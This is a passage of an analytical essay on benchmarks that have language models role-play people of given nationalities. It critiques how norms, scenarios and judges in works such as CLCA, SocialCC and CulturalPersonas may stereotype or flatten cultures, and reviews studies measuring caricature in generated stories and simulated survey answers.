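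First names depend only on gender, so a resident labelled Chinese gets a name from the same pool as one labelled Greek. This at least avoids stereotyped names. But if the pool consists of common Australian names, some profiles will pair an Australian-sounding name with a Vietnamese nationality. A reader might reasonably picture someone who grew up in Australia, but the judge would still apply the Vietnamese norms.

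Families may be just as mixed. The program assigns nationalities before it forms households, and the description of how it pairs couples mentions gender and age but not nationality. If nationality plays no part, only about 17% of couples would share one, the same as for two randomly chosen residents, and so would only about 17% of parent-child pairs.

All nine models that Pham and colleagues tested followed norms relatively well in apartments. The researchers suggest that this is because people there mostly talk to relatives, who are often from a single culture. But if the town's households really are formed without regard to nationality, most conversations between relatives would be cross-cultural, and the high scores would need another explanation, such as easier norms.

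### Results by culture

Pham and colleagues report results as "norm adherence", on which higher is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, did best for every culture. Models from the same family tended to do well or badly on the same cultures, with relatively good results for British, German and Chinese residents. All nine models scored poorly on Scottish and Filipino residents. (The results seem to use "British" for the residents labelled English, although Scots are British too.)

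The paper attributes these gaps to what the models learned in training and describes Scottish and Filipino culture as underrepresented. Both may be underrepresented in the training data, but the Filipino list of norms is the second longest.

A model could also lose points on the Scottish list by playing a "Scottish" resident as an ordinary English-speaking city dweller, even if it has plenty of information about Scotland. That portrayal would be accurate for most Melburnians with Scottish ancestry, but the list consists largely of habits that people on TikTok and Reddit found distinctively Scottish. The scores therefore can't distinguish a model that lacks information about Scottish customs from one that doesn't apply them to this character.

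### Results by number of cultures

Pham and colleagues also compared interactions by how many cultures the partner agents came from. The table shows norm adherence for five of the models, and its last row shows the share of errands that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

| Number of cultures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
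| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, errands completed | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

All nine models had lower norm adherence with seven cultures than with one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's adherence fell from 0.76 to 0.51, while the share of errands it completed fell only from 0.95 to 0.85. Pham and colleagues conclude that models often put finishing the task ahead of behaving appropriately. Their figures don't really support their other claims, that adherence drops consistently and that Llama3-8B degrades the most. Between one culture and seven, Qwen3-14B's score fell by 0.37 and Llama3-8B's by only 0.12. Scores also rose and fell as cultures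 were added. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from 0.36 with five cultures to 0.56 with six and 0.32 with seven. Conversations among that many cultures may have been rare, which would make the averages unreliable.

A larger problem is that the comparison may also vary the number of partners. The designers told every partner to tempt the target, so a conversation with partners from seven cultures has at least seven tempters, while one with partners from a single culture may have only one. The fall in adherence could therefore come from greater social pressure or a more confusing conversation, with culture playing little part. The researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the number of partners fixed and varying only their nationalities.

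The lowest scores are also hard to interpret. If adherence is one minus the violation rate, Llama3-8B's 0.09 means that it broke 91% of the applicable norms in an average step, which is hard to do through an ordinary action like ordering lunch. The judge may sometimes have counted a custom as violated because the target didn't display it. A character would then need to act out its nationality constantly to score well.

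### When the target adapts to someone else

The judge checks only the norms for the target's own nationality. Suppose the Dutch list includes splitting the bill, while the Chinese list includes letting the host pay. A Dutch guest has dinner with a Chinese host, sees that he would like to treat her and lets him pay. Most people would call this tactful, but she loses a point because she didn't follow the Dutch norm.

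Pham and colleagues also score errands completed, coherence, awareness of the surroundings and faithfulness to the profile, but none of these would make up for the loss, because none rewards consideration for a partner's customs. The faithfulness score could even penalise the Dutch woman a second time. The paper defines faithfulness as behaviour consistent with attributes such as age, occupation and nationality, so a judge might decide that she is out of character when she lets someone else pay.

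A target can therefore lose points for accommodating a partner whose custom conflicts with a norm on the target's list. How often this happened is unknown. It would also produce the pattern in the table, because a target that meets more cultures has more occasions to adapt. Pham and colleagues could test this by having the judge rescore the same conversations with the partners' norms included. If much of the drop disappeared, some of the apparent cultural insensitivity would have been targets adapting to their partners' customs.

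A related problem is that the town has no customs of its own. The prompts call it a small city and don't name a country. An Italian and a German in the same office fall under different rules, and neither has to adapt to local practice the way most immigrants do at work.

### How well the judge applies the rules

Pham and colleagues tested the judge against human annotations on 200 items. The annotators agreed with 87.92% of the norm violations it reported (precision), and it found 90.86% of the violations they had marked (recall). The combined F1 score was 89.36.

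This performance is good and looks much better than GPT-4's on SOTOPIA's score for social rules, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. The task is also easier, because this judge has a written rule and only has to decide whether the target broke it.

Pham and colleagues added a method called conformal sampling to show how uncertain the judge is. The judge produces several verdicts on the same case, each with its reasons. The method discards near-duplicates and verdicts to which the model assigns a low probability, and stops when the remaining set passes a threshold that they calibrated on human-annotated examples. The set should then contain at least one verdict that matches the human annotation, with a probability that the user chooses. They tried six risk levels from 5% to 35%, and the average error never exceeded the chosen level.

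This helps find cases that a person should review. If the set contains both "violated" and "not violated", it must include the right answer but doesn't show which one it is, so having both labels is a warning. The guarantee holds only when new cases resemble the ones used for calibration.

Neither test measures whether a norm suits the person. If an annotator is given the rule that Scottish people tip in restaurants and reads that the accountant left no tip, the annotator will mark a violation. The judge will too, even though the accountant has never lived in Scotland and nobody at the table expected a tip. With 200 such cases, the F1 score would be 100 and every verdict would be unfair. Conformal sampling wouldn't help, because it is designed to reproduce the annotator's verdict, which is based on the same rule.

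Researchers would have to validate the norms themselves separately, for example by showing people the conversation without the list and asking whether anyone behaved badly, or by asking Melburnians with Scottish ancestry which of the 346 norms they follow. A high F1 score is still necessary, because a judge that misapplied good norms would be useless.

### The researchers' own caution

Pham and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their ethical statement. They name treating culture as a fixed, uniform set of rules as a central risk of the benchmark, and call the nationality filter "a simplifying proxy". They warn that the norms may miss variation within a culture and the experience of diasporas, and advise against using the scores to make claims about real people or to prescribe correct behaviour. They encourage anyone who extends the benchmark to represent disagreement about norms instead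 of treating the norms as ground truth. One easy way to start would be to weight each norm by its agreement level in CultureBank.

The recommended use, comparing models under controlled conditions, is more defensible because all the models face the same lists and Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead probably reflects some real knowledge of customs. But the bias may not affect every model equally. A model that treats "Scottish" as a set of instructions will have an advantage over one that treats it as a minor detail about someone's family, even if both have the same factual knowledge of Scotland.

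The warning about diasporas also understates how many residents it concerns. English, Irish, Scottish and Italian residents make up about 52% of the town, and most people in Greater Melbourne with each of these ancestries were born in Australia. Relabelling these residents as Australians with, say, a Scottish great-grandfather would be more accurate, but the program would then need a way to decide which Scottish customs, if any, the family had kept.

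## How published pipelines write scenarios for a country

In the simulated town, nationality enters mainly through the norm list. Other research groups write new scenarios for each country, so the country can also affect the names, the setting, the goals and the way a character talks. Three such pipelines date from 2025, and their papers include enough prompts and examples to trace a country label through each step. CLCA uses a model to rewrite existing scenarios, SocialCC uses people to write new ones, and CulturalPersonas uses a model to write new ones from academic articles.

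### Rewriting a scenario for another country

Liu and colleagues designed CLCA (cultural learning-based culture adaptation) to produce training data that would help small models answer questions about values more like people in Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico. The data consists of simulated conversations between people from each country.

Liu and colleagues first prompted GPT-4 to rewrite SOTOPIA-style scenarios, changing the names, occupations, setting, goals and secrets so that the scene could believably happen in the chosen culture. For example, the Alps become Yunnan, and a bar in London becomes a teahouse in Suzhou. The researchers also generated new scenarios from two collections of norms, one of which is the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website with profiles of national cultures.

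The prompt includes an instruction to GPT-4 to use diverse names and occupations, which should prevent some stereotyping, but none to keep details that already fit. The London scene could have stayed in a bar, since Suzhou has bars too. A teahouse setting is a problem only if Chinese characters never meet anywhere else.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B then plays both characters. Each has a name, age, gender, occupation and private goal, and the prompt adds a description of the national culture. Liu and colleagues wrote the description by converting two sets of national scores into words. The first is Hofstede's, which by then had six dimensions. The second comes from the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The description for Japan includes "moderately hierarchical", "highly pragmatic"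 and "uttermost secular".

Every Japanese character gets the same eight phrases, whether the character is a student or a retired priest. Hofstede advised against using national scores to describe individuals in this way. The phrases are also too coarse to describe a country in much detail. The British and German descriptions differ in only two of the eight. The British are described as moderately risk-taking and indulgent, while the Germans are described as moderately avoiding uncertainty and moderately restrained.

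### A filter for cultural fit

GPT-4 next judges each conversation in three steps. It first rates "cultural adherentness", Liu and colleagues' term for whether the conversation aligns with the culture. It then rates general quality, which is bad if the characters repeat themselves towards the end or drift from the setting. Finally, it reviews both ratings and gives a "meta" label of good or bad.

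Liu and colleagues discarded a conversation if GPT-4 was highly confident that its general quality or its meta label was bad. The first rating alone was therefore not enough to discard a conversation. But for the meta label, they prompted GPT-4 to criticise the earlier judgements and then label the conversation's alignment with the culture, so GPT-4 could still reject a conversation at this step for being insufficiently Japanese.

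The prompts contain no norm list, so GPT-4 has to use its own idea of Japanese behaviour. Suppose the characters avoid open disagreement in 60 of 100 Japanese conversations and argue in the other 40. If GPT-4 rejects 10% of the conversations without arguments and half of those with them, 54 and 20 remain. The share without arguments rises from 60% to 73%, although GPT-4 never added a stereotype to any conversation.

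This would flatten the culture more than caricature it. A bland conversation can probably pass, because only a confident rejection counts. One printed example contains hardly anything specific to China: a tourist in a Chinese shopping mall asks a security guard where the restroom is, gets directions and declines an offer to be taken there.

Liu and colleagues ran 1,056 scenarios twice each, and the filter kept 509 of the 2,112 conversations, about 24%. It kept 37% of the conversations for Britain and 17% of those for Japan. Llama 3.1 70B may have written worse Japanese conversations, or GPT-4 may have applied a narrower standard for what counts as Japanese. A count of rejections by reason would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives only the totals.

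After filtering, a model labels the intention behind each turn and explains it by cultural expectations where it can. When the 35-year-old security guard makes an offer to the 45-year-old tourist, the label attributes it to the Chinese custom of showing respect, especially to older people, though a British guard might have made the same offer. The small models then train on both the conversations and the labels, so they can learn a stereotype from a label even when the conversation doesn't contain one.

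Liu and colleagues asked two raters from each country to check the labels in five conversations that had passed the filter. The raters accepted 92% of the cultural explanations for Japan but only 61% for Germany. They judged all five conversations acceptable for China and Japan, and four out of five for the other countries. Sometimes one rater called a conversation excellent and the other called it impossible for the culture. The sample is too small to show whether the filter made the collection more stereotyped, and it leaves out the rejected conversations, which would show what the filter removes.

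### What training on the conversations changed

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on 44 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes. Each model answered as 1,000 people per country, using the age, job and other details of real respondents. The table shows the average distance between the models' answers and the real ones, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

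| Model | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.511 | −0.090 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.632 | 0.608 | −0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.608 | 0.593 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.482 | 0.488 | +0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.596 | 0.552 | −0.043 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.575 | 0.532 | −0.043 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 0.608 | 0.603 | −0.005 |

Training barely improved Mistral and made Qwen2.5 7B slightly worse, although Qwen improved a little when the team asked the questions in each country's own language. The untrained Qwen2.5 7B was closer to the survey than any of the trained models.

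The filter seems to have helped. Llama 3.1 8B improved only to 0.564 when trained on the unfiltered conversations, so more than half of its gain came from filtering. If the filter had kept mostly caricatures, we might expect its answers to move further from the survey responses. But the filter also removes repetitive conversations, which could explain the gain by itself. And a model can answer questions about values more accurately while still playing every Japanese character as deferential.

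It is also unclear how much the cultural details contributed. Training on mathematics or facts from Wikipedia did little or nothing, which suggests that social conversation matters. Liu and colleagues didn't train a model on the original scenarios, with the characters still in the London bar. That comparison would show whether the Suzhou teahouse and the eight phrases add anything. They warn that the conversations may contain stereotypes and caricatures.

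### Scenarios written by people

Wu and colleagues wrote all the SocialCC scenarios by hand, which avoided the risks of generated text. Most of the printed examples involve three people. In one, Mike from China and Kim from Singapore discuss what to bring their Dutch friend Emily, who is in hospital.

Kim is the target agent, which the paper calls the "protagonist". Mike is the partner agent, or "antagonist", and only he has the two norms for this scenario. The first is that chrysanthemums are associated with mourning in the Netherlands. Mike suggests bringing some. If Kim agrees, Mike asks him whether the suggestion might be socially unacceptable, and explains the custom only if Kim still doesn't see the problem. Mike then turns to the second norm, that Dutch people never have to pay bribes, by suggesting extra money for the doctors.

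Emily never speaks, and her profile gives only her age, gender, occupation and country. Kim can't find out whether she likes chrysanthemums, so her nationality is the best guide. The scenario is a fair test of a model's knowledge of a custom, but it is poorly suited to testing whether the model can learn what a particular person is like.

The judge, GPT-4o, gives four scores. The awareness score is 1 if the target notices the problem without a hint and 0 otherwise. Two knowledge scores, also 0 or 1, show whether the target states the custom and the value correctly. The behaviour score runs from 0 to 3 and combines reaching the goal with respecting the culture.

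### Where the customs come from

SocialCC takes its customs from the Cultural Atlas, which is checked more thoroughly than CultureBank, the collection of social media comments that the simulated town uses. According to the Cultural Atlas's *Our Process*, researchers interview community members, show them the draft, send it to outside experts and accept corrections from the public.

According to its *About* page, the Cultural Atlas is written for Australians who may meet first-generation migrants, and it describes the environment those migrants probably know. It covers dominant cultures, compares them with Australian habits, and may give extra space to a minority religion if many of its members have moved to Australia. It also asks readers not to use the profiles to predict how an individual will behave, but SocialCC requires Kim to do so.

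Coverage may also be a problem. According to its *FAQ*, Cultural Atlas has just over 70 profiles and covers the largest migrant groups in Australia first. SocialCC has 37 scenarios for Andorra, but the Atlas may not have had a profile to base them on.

Some Atlas norms are safe to apply to almost anyone. King's Day is a public holiday in the Netherlands regardless of a Dutch colleague's opinion of the king, and a pork buffet is a bad choice for a Saudi guest. Stereotyping is a greater risk with customs that many people ignore. *The Culture Within* (2026), a newer benchmark that also takes its norms from the Atlas, warns that they become stereotypes if readers treat them as universal rules. It adds that a model trained to resist false claims about a culture may dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community.

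### When people write the stereotype

Wu and colleagues drew values from the World Values Survey. They chose statements that over 80% of respondents in a country agreed with, then turned each into a norm about "people from" that country. These norms leave out the up to 20% who disagreed, and often state the majority's view more strongly than the cut-off requires.

In one printed scenario, the norm is that Japanese people "strongly agree" that making their parents proud is a main goal in life. But in the World Values Survey (2023) data file for Japan, only 5.3% of respondents agreed strongly and another 52.3% agreed. Excluding those who didn't know or didn't answer, 73% agreed or agreed strongly, so the statement shouldn't have passed the 80% rule. In the World Values Survey (2024) file for the United States, 29.7% agreed strongly and 49.9% agreed. These figures are unweighted, but the large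 gap contradicts the stereotype of the dutiful Japanese child. People wrote that stereotype into the benchmark even though they were working from the survey.

Another norm, that Egyptians have no confidence in the press at all, has better support. *UK has second-lowest level of trust in press* (Majid, 2023) reports that only 8% of Egyptians had confidence in the press, the lowest figure among 24 countries. But many of the other 92% may have a little confidence in it.

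In four of the five printed examples, the value belongs to the target's own country, so the target has to represent its compatriots. Under the judge's prompt, only a target that acts "in full alignment with the Cultural Value" can get the top behaviour score. Wu and colleagues' list of values includes not wanting homosexuals as neighbours and believing that immigration increases crime. If the judge scores these values the same way, a model will lose points for playing a tolerant person from a country that is assigned one of them.

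The scenarios otherwise change little from country to country. The characters are named Mike, Kim and Emily in all five examples, so the Czech, the Vietnamese and the Egyptian are all called Kim. Two of the examples tell the same story about a company celebration. In one, Kim is Vietnamese and the norm is to have great confidence in the press, while in the other he is Egyptian and the norm is to have no confidence in it.

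The models can add stereotyped cultural details themselves. When Llama 3.1 70B played the Egyptian Kim, it scattered Arabic words through otherwise English sentences and quoted a supposed Egyptian saying. None of the four scores penalises this kind of caricature. Wu and colleagues present the conversation as a success because Kim steered the group away from pork.

### What the SocialCC scores show

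Wu and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2025 and concluded that models have more cultural knowledge than they apply. GPT-4o's results fit this conclusion, since it stated the custom correctly in 61% of scenarios but identified the problem without a hint in only 45%. The two models that identified the problem most often without a hint showed the reverse pattern. GPT-4.1 identified it in 69% of scenarios and stated the custom correctly in 58%, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 68% and 53%.

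A generally cautious model can flag a problem even if it has not learned the custom. In the hospital scenario, Llama 3.1 70B earned a point for awareness by rejecting the chrysanthemums because they suggest death in Chinese culture, although Emily is Dutch. Wu and colleagues see such inferences as a higher form of competence, which is reasonable when two cultures share a symbol. But a model could also earn points by objecting to most gifts.

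A more basic problem with the behaviour score is that the main text and the judge's prompt define 1 and 2 in opposite ways. In the main text, a target gets 2 for respecting the culture without reaching its goal, and 1 for reaching its goal while disregarding the culture. GPT-4.1 got a 1 in 42% of scenarios and a 2 in 0.3%. If GPT-4o, the judge, followed its prompt, GPT-4.1 respected the culture but failed at its task in those 42%, so it would be wrong to read them as cultural insensitivity. Under the main text's definitions, GPT-4.1's average would then be 2.57 instead of 2.16.

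Two graduate students with a background in social psychology rated 450 conversations to check the judge. GPT-4o's accuracy against their ratings was 88% for awareness and for customs, 92% for values and 84% for behaviour. The sample didn't include GPT-4.1, the model with the highest behaviour score. As with the town's judge, high accuracy doesn't show that the norms are true.

### Norms from academic articles

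*Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (Dey, Khanter and colleagues, 2025) introduces CulturalPersonas, a benchmark that started from scholarship instead of a website. It tests whether a model told to be Brazilian, for example, shows the same mix of personality traits as real Brazilians. It covers Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States.

For each country, they searched Google Scholar for terms such as the country's name plus "culture" and collected 30 highly cited articles from psychology, anthropology and cultural studies. GPT-4o then wrote ten norms per country and ten scenarios per norm, using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant text and adds it to the model's prompt. Each scenario has five questions, one for each of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.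 That makes 500 questions per country and 3,000 in all.

Ten norms are very few for a country. Brazil's include the social role of football and *jeitinho*, a knack for improvised solutions. Japan's include punctuality, and South Africa's include *Ubuntu*, the idea that people depend on one another. Each norm supplies a tenth of a country's scenarios, so as many of Brazil's are about football as about any other norm, however much that norm covers.

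The result can be stereotyped even if the sources are sound. An anthropologist might write 30 pages on who uses *jeitinho*, when, and who disapproves, but GPT-4o is prompted for single sentences about the "core values/important aspects of individuals living in" the country, which leaves little room for that detail. The scenarios can also introduce new assumptions. In a Saudi example, Ahmed is an engineer while his wife, Noor, looks after the children, cooks and cleans.

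For each country, two students born and raised there checked the material. They reviewed all ten norms but only ten of the 100 scenarios and 50 of the 500 questions. Agreement on the norms was at least 90% in every country, but the students were judging whether a norm was relevant to the country, and a stereotype can easily be relevant. For example, most people, including Brazilians who never watch football, would agree that football is relevant to Brazil.

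The students had to identify the norm behind each scenario. They mostly agreed, which Dey and colleagues take as evidence that the scenarios reflect the culture. This check favours scenarios that make the norm obvious. The norm is easy to spot if a Japanese man arrives ten minutes early and reviews his notes. The students might fail to match a scene to the norm if he arrives on time and the scene is about something else, even though that scene may be more typical of his life.

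The models' test prompt describes a person "born and raised in" the country who practises many of its traditions, and names two of the ten norms. With these prompts, the models' traits were closer to human data on CulturalPersonas than on five other personality tests. In the multiple-choice version, the average distance was 12–34% smaller, depending on the country and the comparison test. For Saudi Arabia, however, the human data came from only 98 people. In their examples of good answers, Dey and colleagues prefer an apology to a Japanese colleague in which the speaker bows deeply. Bowing is plausible there, but if designers rate answers higher for including a visible national gesture, they will tend to choose caricatured ones.

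### What each pipeline takes from the country label

The entries for SocialCC's names and places are based on its printed examples.

| | CLCA | SocialCC | CulturalPersonas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Local names, such as Kenji | Same names for every country | Local names, such as Ahmed |
| Places | Local settings, such as a teahouse | Mostly generic, such as a hospital | Local settings, such as a football game in Rio |
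| Values | Eight phrases shared by all characters from a country | A survey statement about a country's people | Included in the ten norms |
| Rules | Atlas norms in some scenarios, plus GPT-4's idea of cultural fit | A custom or date from the Atlas | Ten norms per country, two in each persona |
| Personality | No separate traits | None | Comparison with the country's measured traits |

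## Generated characters compared with real people

The Suzhou teahouse and the deep bow to a Japanese colleague are single examples from published prompts and scenarios. To find out whether a model habitually uses such details, researchers need many texts generated from the same instruction and something to compare them with. They have mostly studied stories, forum comments and survey answers rather than benchmark scenarios, but the task is similar because the model has to portray a person based on a cultural label.

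### Two tests for caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed two tests for caricature in generated text. Suppose a model writes 100 forum comments about health as "a Hispanic person". For comparison, it also writes 100 about health as "a person", and 100 as "a Hispanic person" with no topic given.

One test checks whether the persona label changes the text. A classifier (a program that learns to sort texts) trains on 80% of the two sets of health comments and sorts the remaining 20%. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, while 100% means the persona's comments are always recognisable. High accuracy isn't a fault by itself, since real groups differ on some subjects.

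The other test checks whether the comments are about the persona more than about health. The researchers pick out the words that distinguish the Hispanic persona's comments on no topic from the default person's comments on health, and vice versa. The first list might include "heritage" and the second "diet". They convert the words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting the average topic word from the average persona word gives a direction that runs from topic to persona. Each set of comments then gets an average similarity *s* to that direction, which the researchers rescale:

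exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Here s_topic is the figure for the default person's comments about health, and s_persona is the figure for the Hispanic persona's comments when no topic is given. If s_topic is 0.10, s_persona is 0.40, and the figure for the comments being tested is 0.25, the exaggeration is (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.40 − 0.10) = 0.5, halfway between a comment about health and a comment about being Hispanic.

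These results are dated, since they come from GPT-4 in 2023. Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas, which covered ethnicity, gender, age and politics but not nationality. The classifier did better than chance for every persona, and in an interview format its accuracy was above 95% for each one. In forum comments, exaggeration was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas and relatively low for Asian personas.

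Exaggeration was also higher for general topics, such as health, than for specific ones, such as overcoming a fear of driving. If this still holds, a model is less likely to caricature a character who has to sell a phone for at least $610 than one with no specific task. Caricature would be more likely at the earlier stage, when a designer asks a model for "a scenario set in Egypt" and specifies nothing else.

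A low score doesn't rule out a stereotype. GPT-4's comments as "a woman" showed little exaggeration by this measure, although one was a happy review of a vacuum cleaner. The comments it wrote as a woman without a given topic were already about housework, and the test measures drift towards the persona and doesn't check for particular content.

The tests also lack a human baseline, so they can't show how recognisable a real group's comments would be. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) includes one for social and political groups, such as Republicans and Democrats. Classifiers that predicted the group from word associations distinguished the groups more accurately when a model had produced the words than when people had.

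### Stories for 236 countries

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed for each country.

Most of the stories examined had the same plot. Someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that the community is losing its traditions, and saves it by organising an event. In a story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the protagonist holds a festival of traditional dance. In the Norwegian stories, a girl walks into the forest and meets a spirit, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance, and she then organises the village.

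Stories generated for the same country also repeat titles and names. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories have the title "The Whispering Pines", and 23 of the 50 American titles begin with "The Last Train". The Norwegian heroine is usually called Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin. Rettberg and Wigers, who work in Bergen, note that Freya is a very rare name in Norway today and that deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords. They add that the best-known Norwegian folk tales have almost the opposite plot, in which Ash Lad leaves home, wins a princess and half a kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

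The stories are flattened, because 50 Norwegian protagonists share a few names and one adventure. They are also caricatures, because that adventure is full of fjords and spirits. Conflict mostly stays in the background. Most of the Israeli protagonists have one Jewish and one Arab parent or make friends with an Arab neighbour, and a festival or a mural settles the local tension. Such muted conflict would be a problem in a benchmark, where the characters' goals are supposed to clash.

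A request for "a Norwegian story" invites Norwegian symbols in a way that a request for a quarrel between two colleagues in Oslo would not. Rettberg and Wigers ask whether the prompt caused the similarity between the stories. Its wording matters, since when they dropped the word "potential" in their trials, most stories came out in the country's own language.

### Removing the national words

Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, measured how much of a story changes with the nationality of the children it is written for. Five models each wrote five children's stories for every combination of 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, and 193 nationalities, for a total of 120,625 stories per model.

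The researchers trained a classifier to predict the nationality from the story. On GPT-4o mini's stories it was almost always right, with an F1 score of 0.968, compared with 0.005 for random guessing. They then hid words from the stories, starting with those most strongly associated with each nationality. Once they had hidden 11% of the words, the classifier did no better than chance. Across the five models, this threshold ranged from 9% to 17%.

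The remaining text often repeated the same phrases. "There lived a young boy named" appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, followed by a name such as Timmy, Liwei, Julien or Arjun. In 58 of them, a child loved to play a sport, such as baseball for the American, cricket for the Indian and hockey for the Canadian. Schools had names like Maplewood in Canada and Hanbok, the word for traditional Korean dress, in South Korea.

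The stories differ in most of their wording, though. Two GPT-4o mini stories on the same topic for different nationalities shared only 1.6% of their four-word sequences, while two for the same nationality shared 2.2%. With the national words hidden, the figures were 2.1% and 2.5%. Stories for different nationalities were then 83% as similar as stories for the same one, so nationality had little effect on the rest of the wording. But the method compares exact sequences of words, so it would miss a difference in values that the model expressed in similar phrases.

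Bhatt and colleagues also compared the national words with a list of known stereotypes. The overlap was small. In GPT-4o mini's stories, it was highest for Australia, at 1.9%. They report that the stereotypes were offensive on average for 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia. This result is fragile. Each stereotype's offensiveness is the average of three raters' whole-number scores, so it is always a multiple of one third. The ten highest country averages for GPT-4o mini are also all multiples of one third, which suggests that most of them depend on a single word.

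### Jobs and schooling

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) looked for links between characters' attributes, such as a tendency to make Nigerians farmers or Indians engineers, which a word list can't show. It covered about 650,000 short stories by 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as region of origin, and gave a situation, such as a job interview. Three models then extracted the character's other attributes from each story.

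The researchers counted a link only if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, where

lift = share of characters with attribute b among those given attribute a / share with attribute b among all characters

For example, if 20% of all characters had only basic education but 48% of Latin American characters did, the lift would be 48/20 = 2.4. A panel of 247 people in the UK then rated how harmful each link was. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful links. The table shows Le Jeune and colleagues' figures for some of the harmful links involving origin.

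| Attribute in the prompt | Attribute the model tended to add | Models with this link | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | Sub-Saharan African origin | 18 of 23 | 3.4 |
| South or Central American origin | Basic education | 14 of 23 | 2.4 |
| Job in healthcare | Sub-Saharan African origin | 6 of 23 | 3.4 |
| Job in science or technology | South Asian origin | 4 of 23 | 2.5 |
| Low income | North African origin | 3 of 23 | 2.1 |
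| Sub-Saharan African origin | Job in agriculture | 2 of 23 | 3.4 |

Benchmark designers usually start by choosing a country, so the rows that begin with an origin are the most relevant. The link between Latin America and basic education is common, but only two models reliably made African characters farmers. This is better than one might fear, but the threshold is strict, and a model that made Africans farmers 1.9 times as often as other characters would not be counted. The regions are also so broad that stereotypes about Mexicans and Argentinians could cancel out in the figure for Latin America.

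"Basic education" here includes people who finished high school, so the link with Latin America may partly match real differences in schooling. Le Jeune and colleagues treat harm and accuracy as separate questions. They asked a British panel of raters whether each pattern was common in reality, but the panel's opinions can't replace a comparison with census data.

### Whether the details are wrong

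Word counts and classifiers show that a model repeats a detail, but not whether the detail is false. For example, many Indians do play cricket, so a story that mentions it is not necessarily wrong. In *TALES* (2025), 108 annotators from 71 regions of India marked misrepresentations of their own cultures in stories by six models. Errors were common in all six, especially for lesser-known regions and in stories written in Indian languages. They often concerned food, social practices and norms.

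The team then turned the marked passages into questions about culture, and the models answered them with surprisingly high accuracy. So someone who knows the culture has to read the scenarios, even if the model passed a test of its cultural knowledge before writing them.

Even a careful reader may not notice what a model has left out. Professional writers in *Fabula* (2026) describe asking for a Muslim character and getting only a generic Muslim name. One writer wanted a sassy older woman like the Central Asian women they knew, but the model kept producing a bland one. Such texts contain nothing exaggerated or false, so testing for caricature or searching for errors would not detect the problem.

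### Measuring the gaps between countries

Simulated survey answers are easier to compare with reality because real people have answered the same questions. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to measure whether a simulation makes countries too similar or too different.

For each question, they average the countries' answer distributions and measure how far each country is from that average. Their measure of distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

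D(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

H is the entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and grows as the answers spread out. D is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two with no answers in common. The average of D over all countries and questions is the cultural divergence, CD. Cultural Divergence Preservation, or CDP, is the simulated figure as a percentage of the human one:

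CDP = CD_simulated / CD_human

Suppose 60% of people in country A and 40% in country B answer yes to a question. The average is 50%. For country A, D = 0.9928 − (0.9710 + 1)/2 = 0.0073, and by symmetry D is the same for country B. The table compares this case with three imaginary simulations.

| | Yes in A | Yes in B | CD | CDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 0.0073 | 100% |
| Gap halved | 55% | 45% | 0.0018 | 25% |
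| Gap doubled | 70% | 30% | 0.0303 | 415% |
| Countries swapped | 40% | 60% | 0.0073 | 100% |

The divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap, so a CDP of 400% means a gap only about twice as large as at 100%. The last row shows a more serious limitation, which Chae and colleagues acknowledge. A simulation that reverses the difference between the countries still gets a perfect score.

They call a CDP below 100% flattening and one above 100% caricature. A low CDP means that the simulated differences between countries are smaller than those in surveys. *Compression* is a clearer name for this than flattening, because a simulation can make countries more alike without reducing the variety among the people in each.

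### What three kinds of persona did to the gaps

Chae and colleagues simulated 300 people per country with each of four small open models. The models answered six questions from the World Values Survey for six countries and a 50-item personality test for three. The researchers compared three ways of describing a respondent. The last column of the table gives the square root of CDP, which roughly converts it into the size of the gaps.

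| What the model received | CDP | Gaps relative to real ones |
|---|---|---|
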